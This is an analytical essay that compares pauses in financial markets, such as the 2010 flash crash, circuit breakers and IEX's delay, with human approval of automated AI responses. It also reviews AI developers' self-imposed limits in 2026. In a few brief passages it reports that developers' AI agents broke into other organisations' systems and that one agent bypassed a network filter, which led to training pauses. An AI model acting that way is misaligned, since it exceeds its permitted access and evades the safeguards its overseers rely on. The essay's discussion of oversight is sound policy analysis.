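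Some strategists expect governments to act deliberately against foreign developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state aggressively tried to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

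Sabotage of this kind would be a countermeasure that a government can almost always delay, because training a large model takes weeks or months. A day of deliberation uses less than 2% of a sixty-day training run, whereas a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war. A supporter of the strategy might reply that a self-improving AI system could become dangerous within hours. That would justify watching the project closely and preparing options early, but it is hard to imagine evidence so clear that a machine should order the attack without human approval.

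The larger danger is that a government expecting sabotage may mistake an ordinary training failure, caused by faulty chips or software errors, for an attack. If its response were automatic, the malfunction could start an escalation. Deterrence by sabotage therefore makes human approval more valuable, especially if the reviewer can get technical evidence from the developer.

Experts disagree about how likely such preventive attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Patell and Guest add that a rival may doubt that overwhelming AI power is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Modest reassurance might be enough for such a rival.

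A private developer that suspects state sabotage should isolate its systems, preserve the evidence and call its own government. If its software struck back automatically, the foreign state could reasonably treat the strike as an act of the developer's country, even though nobody in the government there had approved it.

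## What happened when one trading venue slowed down and others did not?

Rival financial companies have let automated systems trade against one another for decades. Some of these programs respond to a price change in far less than a thousandth of a second. Exchanges have sometimes slowed this trading while their competitors did not. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when one exchange halted a product that only it offered, and another slowed trading in shares that people could also sell elsewhere.

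### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash together. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the market had already been falling that day when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

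The company's program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume without adding lasting buyers, so the company's program sold faster. If volume rose from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, the program's target would rise from 900 to 4,500. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

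The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 that day, the E-Mini's price fell by more than 5%.

### CME's five-second halt

At 2:45:28, CME's software automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group, the exchange's owner, told Congress that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points, a sign that buyers had almost disappeared. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

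When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points, or about 4%. In slides for a meeting later that month, the SEC (2010) dated the start of the rebound to CME's halt. The final report concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset.

The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the recovery can't have come from the program stopping. Buyers probably returned. They might have done so after a 5% fall even without the halt, and we can't test that, but the timing fits CME's explanation well.

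Sellers had little chance to avoid the halt. They could have sold a fund that tracks the same index, or the shares themselves, but few would have rearranged a large sale in five seconds. Many traders used the E-Mini's price as a guide to the rest of the market, so its recovery probably helped prices elsewhere.

### The New York Stock Exchange's slow mode

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own way of slowing trading, called a liquidity replenishment point. If a share's price moved too far too quickly, the exchange paused automatic order matching, and a specialist on the trading floor helped to find a price. This gave a person a larger role than CME's halt did, but it applied only on the NYSE, so other venues could keep trading the same share.

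Other venues could also ignore the NYSE's prices while it was slow. The US trade-through rule generally stops a venue from trading a share at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. But the rule protects only prices available for immediate, automatic trading, so an exchange that switched to manual trading lost its protection.

CME Group argued that slowing trading on one venue but not others made the crash worse. It pointed to Procter & Gamble, Accenture and 3M, in which the NYSE slowed trading at 2:45:52, 2:46:10 and 2:50:36 respectively. Their shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover, and some Accenture shares sold for a penny. According to CME, the decline continued as orders moved to venues that may have had fewer buyers.

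Moving even a small fraction of sell orders off the slow exchange can push prices down sharply if the other venues have few buyers. Suppose investors want to sell 10,000 shares, and buyers near the current price want 8,000 on the slow exchange and 500 elsewhere. If only a fifth of the shares for sale move, 2,000 reach venues with buyers for only 500 near that price. The other 1,500 sell at whatever lower prices are bid there, even if buyers on the slow exchange are offering more.

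CME was defending its own market, but regulators took the possibility seriously. Their preliminary report in May 2010 listed the NYSE's lone slowdown as one of six hypotheses, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Mary Schapiro, the SEC chair, said that differing rules across exchanges had made the disruption worse.

The NYSE's slow mode may have worsened the crash, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause, despite its timing. It applied to shares that were already falling unusually fast, and many of these would have kept falling without it. About 70% of the securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Most of these funds were listed on an electronic exchange that did not use the slow mode. The slowdown could still have hurt them indirectly, because a fund is hard to price when the prices of the shares it holds are in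 doubt.

### When many firms paused on their own

The final report gives more weight to another set of pauses. Many firms earn money by standing ready to buy and sell shares all day. At about 2:45, their systems stopped automatically because prices had passed preset limits. The firms had designed these pauses so traders and risk managers could assess the market before trading again. Some of those people then decided to trade less or withdraw completely.

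This pause was much closer to a human decision point than CME's halt, and each firm had adopted it alone. It made sense for a firm that feared its data were wrong or that the exchanges might later cancel its trades. But sellers depended on these firms to buy, and when many stopped at once, sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", offers to buy at absurd prices, such as a penny, that firms posted to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from the securities' earlier values.

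A state that delayed a countermeasure would not usually cause the same harm as a trading firm that waited, because it would be withholding an attack rather than a purchase that others need. The comparison fits shared defences better. If several allies each protected part of a border with automatic missile defences, and all added human approval without telling one another, an attacker could find gaps that none of them had expected.

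### Why the new rules covered every venue

In June 2010, regulators and the exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every American venue stopped trading it for five minutes. The trial began with the companies in the S&P 500 and soon covered many more.

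A permanent system replaced the trial in 2013. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, commonly 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses everywhere for five minutes.

Regulators also tightened the older rule that halts the entire stock market. The rule did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because it required a fall of at least 10%, and the Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest. Since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted the market four times in March 2020.

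If a common rule makes all exchanges pause together, sellers can't take their orders to a competitor with fewer buyers, and no competitor can gain business by staying open. The rule also has to cover trading outside exchanges, which made up more than half of American share trading in late 2024, according to Markets Media. Similarly, CME Group (2010) called for uniform standards for cancelling trades, set in advance so that firms would know whether a purchase in a crisis would stand.

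These rules work because the SEC can impose them on every venue. A government could impose similar rules on rival developers in its own country, but nobody could impose them on rival states.

### IEX, an exchange that chose to be slower

IEX, which became a US stock exchange in June 2016, has slowed trading on its own venue without waiting for a common rule. It delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (0.00035 seconds) by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre.

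The delay protects people whose orders are already waiting on the exchange. Suppose an investor has asked IEX to buy a share at the market price, currently $10.00, and the price elsewhere drops to $9.99. A fast trader sees the change and tries to sell to the investor at $10.00 before IEX can update the order. With the delay, IEX receives the new price and lowers the investor's order before the trader's order arrives. Using speed to profit from other people's out-of-date prices is called latency arbitrage.

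IEX has survived and grown. By its own figures, it handled 8.6% of trading on American exchanges in the third quarter of 2026, and 4.3% of all share trading. Its president, Bryan Harkins, put its share of exchange trading at 6% at the end of 2025 in Markets Media's *Outlook 2026* (2025). But a delay doesn't guarantee success. NYSE American, a smaller exchange with the same owner as the NYSE, introduced the same delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

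The trade-through rule has helped IEX. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains that because of the rule, even a new exchange with very little volume can count on traders connecting to it. IEX's prices kept the rule's protection, which the NYSE's slow mode lost, because the SEC decided in 2016 that a delay of less than a thousandth of a second was too short to matter.

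But the rule can't account for all of IEX's business. It protects only the best price each exchange displays (Mondaq, *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule*, 2026). Harkins says IEX also handled more than a quarter of exchange trading at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. That trading relies on hidden orders, which the rule does not protect, so many customers must have chosen IEX for other reasons.

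A better test may come soon. *Exchanges Ask SEC To Delay Trade-Through Rule Withdrawal* (Corso, 2026) reports that the SEC proposed abolishing the rule in June 2026 and that some of the largest exchanges have asked it to wait. In an investor newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects the change in early 2027. If IEX kept its share of trading afterwards, that would be stronger evidence that a slow exchange can compete without help from a common rule.

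### Why established exchanges stay fast

Larger exchanges may not offer a slower market even if some investors prefer one. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) explain why in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*. In their model, competition keeps trading fees low, and exchanges make their profits by selling speed, such as faster connections and data. A design that ended latency arbitrage would also end much of the demand for speed, so an exchange has less reason to change than would be good for the market as a whole.

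Suppose an exchange earns $100 million a year from selling speed, and a slower design would end that income but bring in $40 million in new fees. The exchange would lose $60 million by changing, even if investors saved far more. A newcomer that earned nothing from speed would gain the $40 million, at least until others copied it. This model fits IEX, which was a newcomer, but one successful exchange is weak evidence for it.

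Sellers of automatic cyber defences, such as Google, have a similar interest in speed.

### Applying this to human approval

A pause by one side works better when the activity it stops can't move elsewhere. The same is true within an organisation. If a company requires approval before its security software attacks another network, but a second tool can launch the same attack without approval, an AI agent or a hurried engineer may use the second tool. The requirement should therefore apply to the action, whichever system carries it out. For a state, it should cover every unit that could make the same strike.

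The rule is less informative about a rival's actions. CME could stop both buyers and sellers because every E-Mini trade went through its computers. A state that pauses its own response doesn't stop the other side's attack, so it resembles a single trading firm more than an exchange.

The pauses that worked best were also automatic, and far too short for anyone to review a decision. A ten-minute review lasts 120 times as long as CME's five-second halt and about 1.7 million times as long as IEX's delay. CME's halt was long enough because many traders were already watching the market and could act as soon as it reopened. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, but a missile strike can't be reversed.

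## What have AI developers done when rivals were free not to follow?

In 2026, American regulators could not make all AI developers pause together, the way they can with stock exchanges. Several developers still limited themselves without knowing whether their rivals would follow. Most of these limits applied to model development, and hardly any to automated responses.

| What the company limited | Step in 2026 | What rivals did |
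|---|---|---|
| Responses | No clear example; OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts speeds containment up | – |
| Use | Anthropic refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons | OpenAI announced a similar ban in July |
| Development | OpenAI paused some training in August and September | Anthropic paused some of its own in August, after its own incidents |
| Development | Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks | No known match |
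| Freedom from outside scrutiny | Anthropic offered outside evaluators permanent access | OpenAI promised the same |

Only the limit on weapons directly concerns human approval. The other steps help show how much a company loses by holding back alone.

### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Anthropic was negotiating a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined such weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets.

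Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI was too unreliable for them, not because he opposed autonomy in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, and offered to work with the department on making AI more reliable. Like Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement, his definition leaves it unclear whether a supervisor's veto would be enough. Anthropic was therefore probably asking for less than a human decision point before every attack.

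According to Amodei, the department threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He pointed out that the label implies Claude is a danger, while invoking the Act implies it is essential. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said new contract language from the department made "virtually no progress" on either use.

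On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the supply chain designation to the company. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the designation required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits, each concerning a different law. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. A week later, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top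 Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1 under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required a bad motive. The government only had to show that its concern was reasonable. It pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. The second example is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

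The department feared that people might die if Claude stopped cooperating during an operation. This is a reasonable objection to limits that a supplier builds into a model, but a weaker objection to requiring human approval. A force that requires an officer's approval knows about the delay beforehand and can train for it, whereas a model's refusal may come as a surprise. The armed forces could avoid the problem by writing the approval requirement into their own procedures.

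The September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. It doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

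OpenAI says its contracts with the department contain similar limits. Its principles of 8 July rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions, and using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI's account of its contracts is accurate, the department accepted much the same limit from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic.

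The wording may explain part of this, since a model that only recommends targets might not "direct" a weapon. Enforcement may also differ. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, whereas a contract can rely on the customer to comply. Or the department may have cared more about Anthropic's public criticism than about the limit, as Judge Lin's findings suggest.

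It isn't clear that Anthropic's refusal slowed any weapon. In March the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department could also turn to another supplier, much as investors in 2010 could sell their shares on another exchange. OpenAI's ban leaves the department fewer alternatives, but OpenAI might have adopted it without Anthropic's example.

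Anthropic's customer harmed it more than its rivals did. Anthropic could probably afford to lose the contract, since Amodei says it had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. An order that every military contractor stop doing business with Anthropic was a much larger threat, and the company needed a court to lift it.

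### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Two days before Amodei's statement, Anthropic had abandoned another commitment, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Under the new version, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to a Semafor report that month, which described the purpose as avoiding a slowdown in development.

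The old pledge had no time limit. If adequate safeguards had taken two years to develop, Anthropic would have had to wait that long while competitors built more capable models, perhaps with weaker safeguards. By comparison, refusing one military use risked losing one customer. The new condition protects the company's position, but it allows Anthropic to continue development when competition is closest and developers are most tempted to cut corners.

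### The pauses after the summer's incidents

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

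In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent bypassed a network filter, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with the pretraining of Anthropic's next model moved from November to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*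 (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. It may delay further if that work isn't good enough by January.

These pauses lost less ground to rivals than the old pledge could have, mostly because they were short. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by 16 weeks. A six-week delay reduces the lead to about ten weeks if the rival keeps working at the same speed, whereas a two-year pause would put the company far behind. A lead also makes longer delays possible. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes this and points out that the delay lasted much longer than six weeks.

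The companies also paused only part of their work. During its pretraining delay, Anthropic continued small-scale research and reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. A company that stopped selling its existing models would lose revenue immediately.

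In August and September, the companies were also repairing faults in their own systems, which is worthwhile whatever rivals do. Poor testing can also lead to lawsuits. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. By contrast, Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the pretraining delay, as quoted in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026). Still, Anthropic spent part of the delay protecting its weights from theft, which benefits the company even if no rival pauses.

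The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. But it accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Shares rose about 7% on the morning Amodei's essay appeared, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the delay.

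Amodei also announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. For 14 days after finishing such a model, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. The wait gives researchers time to study the new model before it helps build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

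If a company finished three such models a year, the 14-day rule would delay its research by at most six weeks a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by up to 26 to 39 weeks, far more than a 16-week lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue with older models. But the difference between the two waits may explain why Anthropic is trying the short one alone and asking for a law on the long one.

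### Outside evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. Anthropic also offered outside evaluators permanent access, under which they would work inside the company with the same access as an employee, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

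A rival can match this offer fairly easily, because evaluators don't have to slow anything down. The evaluators may learn trade secrets, but confidentiality terms can reduce that risk. One company's measures can also spread through hiring, according to Amodei. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

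In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that the effects are usually good, but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they expect Anthropic to like. He also thinks that copying even the best current practices would not make AI safe enough.

Evaluators could help considerably in verifying that companies require human approval. Foreign inspectors can't see whether a launcher needs an officer's approval to fire, but an evaluator with an employee's access could check the settings of a company's security software on any day. The evaluator could also time the approvals, read the evidence that reviewers saw, and watch an unannounced drill. These checks would be more informative than an annual audit, which a company can prepare for.

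Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the evaluators would still be much weaker than the bank supervisors Anthropic compares them to. A bank doesn't pay its supervisor directly, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. They propose that developers pay evaluators through a shared fund, and that someone independent of the chief executive have the power to stop certain actions, such as letting autonomous agents operate outside a test environment.

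That would be a human decision point controlled by an outsider. It would work for a planned deployment but be too slow for containment. The outsider may also not use this power. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. The Swiss bank's supervisor had expressed concerns for years but had not used its strongest powers by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.

By early December, it was unclear how far either company had carried out its promise. Amodei's November essay called for a law giving evaluators at frontier developers nearly the same access as employees. On 20 October, OpenAI told California's governor that it supported mandatory annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls". Neither statement is evidence that evaluators had started work. Anthropic's training delay would be a simple test, because an evaluator could confirm the planned and actual dates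 without revealing anything about the model, if the contract allowed publication.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could help a company check that it follows its own approval rules, but they don't require human approval before an automated response.

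Because rivals signed together, each has some reason to expect the others to act. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. It resembles unverified promises between states, which help most when the signatories would gain little by breaking them. Developers would probably gain little by breaking a promise to hire an auditor, but they may gain more by releasing a profitable model they had promised to delay.

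Binding rules were still limited at the end of November. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Amodei was still asking for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let officials block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Such a law would also apply to American rivals, so a cautious company would no longer lose ground to them. It would not bind foreign developers in the same way.

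Experts also disagree about which controls the law should require. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, has called technical kill switches redundant. A kill switch stops a system that is already acting, while an approval requirement keeps it from acting until someone agrees.

### Do lasting rules usually start with one party?

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue from history for acting alone. They list fifty older mechanisms for checking power or stopping dangerous actions, from quarantine to the flight recorder, and conclude that almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. If they are right, a developer that requires human approval when its rivals do not is starting the way almost all of these mechanisms did.

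The list gives only limited support for this. It labels each mechanism by the questions and proposals it illustrates, but not by who adopted it first or whether that party acted alone, so a reader can't check the count. Some examples were joint from the start, such as the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites. For six other mechanisms, including car recalls, share prospectuses and banks' capital requirements, the list cites laws that applied to competing companies at the same time. A law may copy a practice that one company began, but the list doesn't show whether any of these laws did.

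In many of the other examples, no rival could gain by refusing to follow, as when a government creates an ombudsman or a sports body appoints a referee. Toyota's andon cord is a better comparison, because any worker could pull it to stop the production line while other carmakers' lines kept moving. But stopping to fix a fault also improved Toyota's own cars, so pulling the cord is closer to repairing an AI system than to giving up an advantage.

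Selection is a more serious problem. The examples were chosen to illustrate principles of governance, and a rule that one company tried and soon dropped may have left no record. If 1,000 organisations each adopted a rule alone and 48 of those rules lasted, while ten groups each adopted a rule jointly and two of those lasted, 96% of the surviving rules would have begun with one party. But only 4.8% of the rules adopted alone would have lasted, compared with 20% of the joint ones.

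A fair test would take every rule that companies in one industry adopted alone during a given period, then count how many were still in force five years later and how many rivals had copied them. NYSE American dropped its trading delay after two years, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that failures are not rare. Rosenbacke and colleagues include mechanisms that later failed, such as Enron's auditor, but these failed only after they were already widespread. They also say that their examples are illustrations rather than evidence that a mechanism would work for AI.

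### Publishing who can stop what

The paper's proposal doesn't depend on its historical claim. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can override that person, and who must be told about an override. Each answer should name a responsible person and include the date the arrangement began and a number that outsiders can measure. The developer should also say whether anyone has used the stop or tested it under independent observation.

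Publishing this doesn't require a company to slow down or reveal what its models can do, so it would lose little if no rival followed. The authors would leave binding limits on training and release to a later contract that would take effect only after a certain number of developers had signed. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may benefit if companies adopt the idea.

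A company could publish, for example, that since 1 March only its head of security and her deputy can approve an automated response that acts on somebody else's system. It could add that they received 14 requests in six months and refused three, and that two more were changed after a colleague objected. An observer should test containment by checking that the company can stop its own system quickly, and countermeasures by checking that the system does nothing when neither approver answers.

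Publishing the approvers' names creates a security problem. The authors acknowledge that a map of who holds power also shows whom to pressure, and an attacker could impersonate, threaten or distract the head of security. A company could instead publish the approvers' positions and give their names only to its outside evaluators. The evaluators could then still hold a particular person responsible, though the public would find it harder to do so.

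Reviewers may refuse often because they are careful or because the detector raises too many false alarms. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore consider the number of refusals less informative than the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. A company could also publish how its reviewers performed in exercises with planted false alarms.
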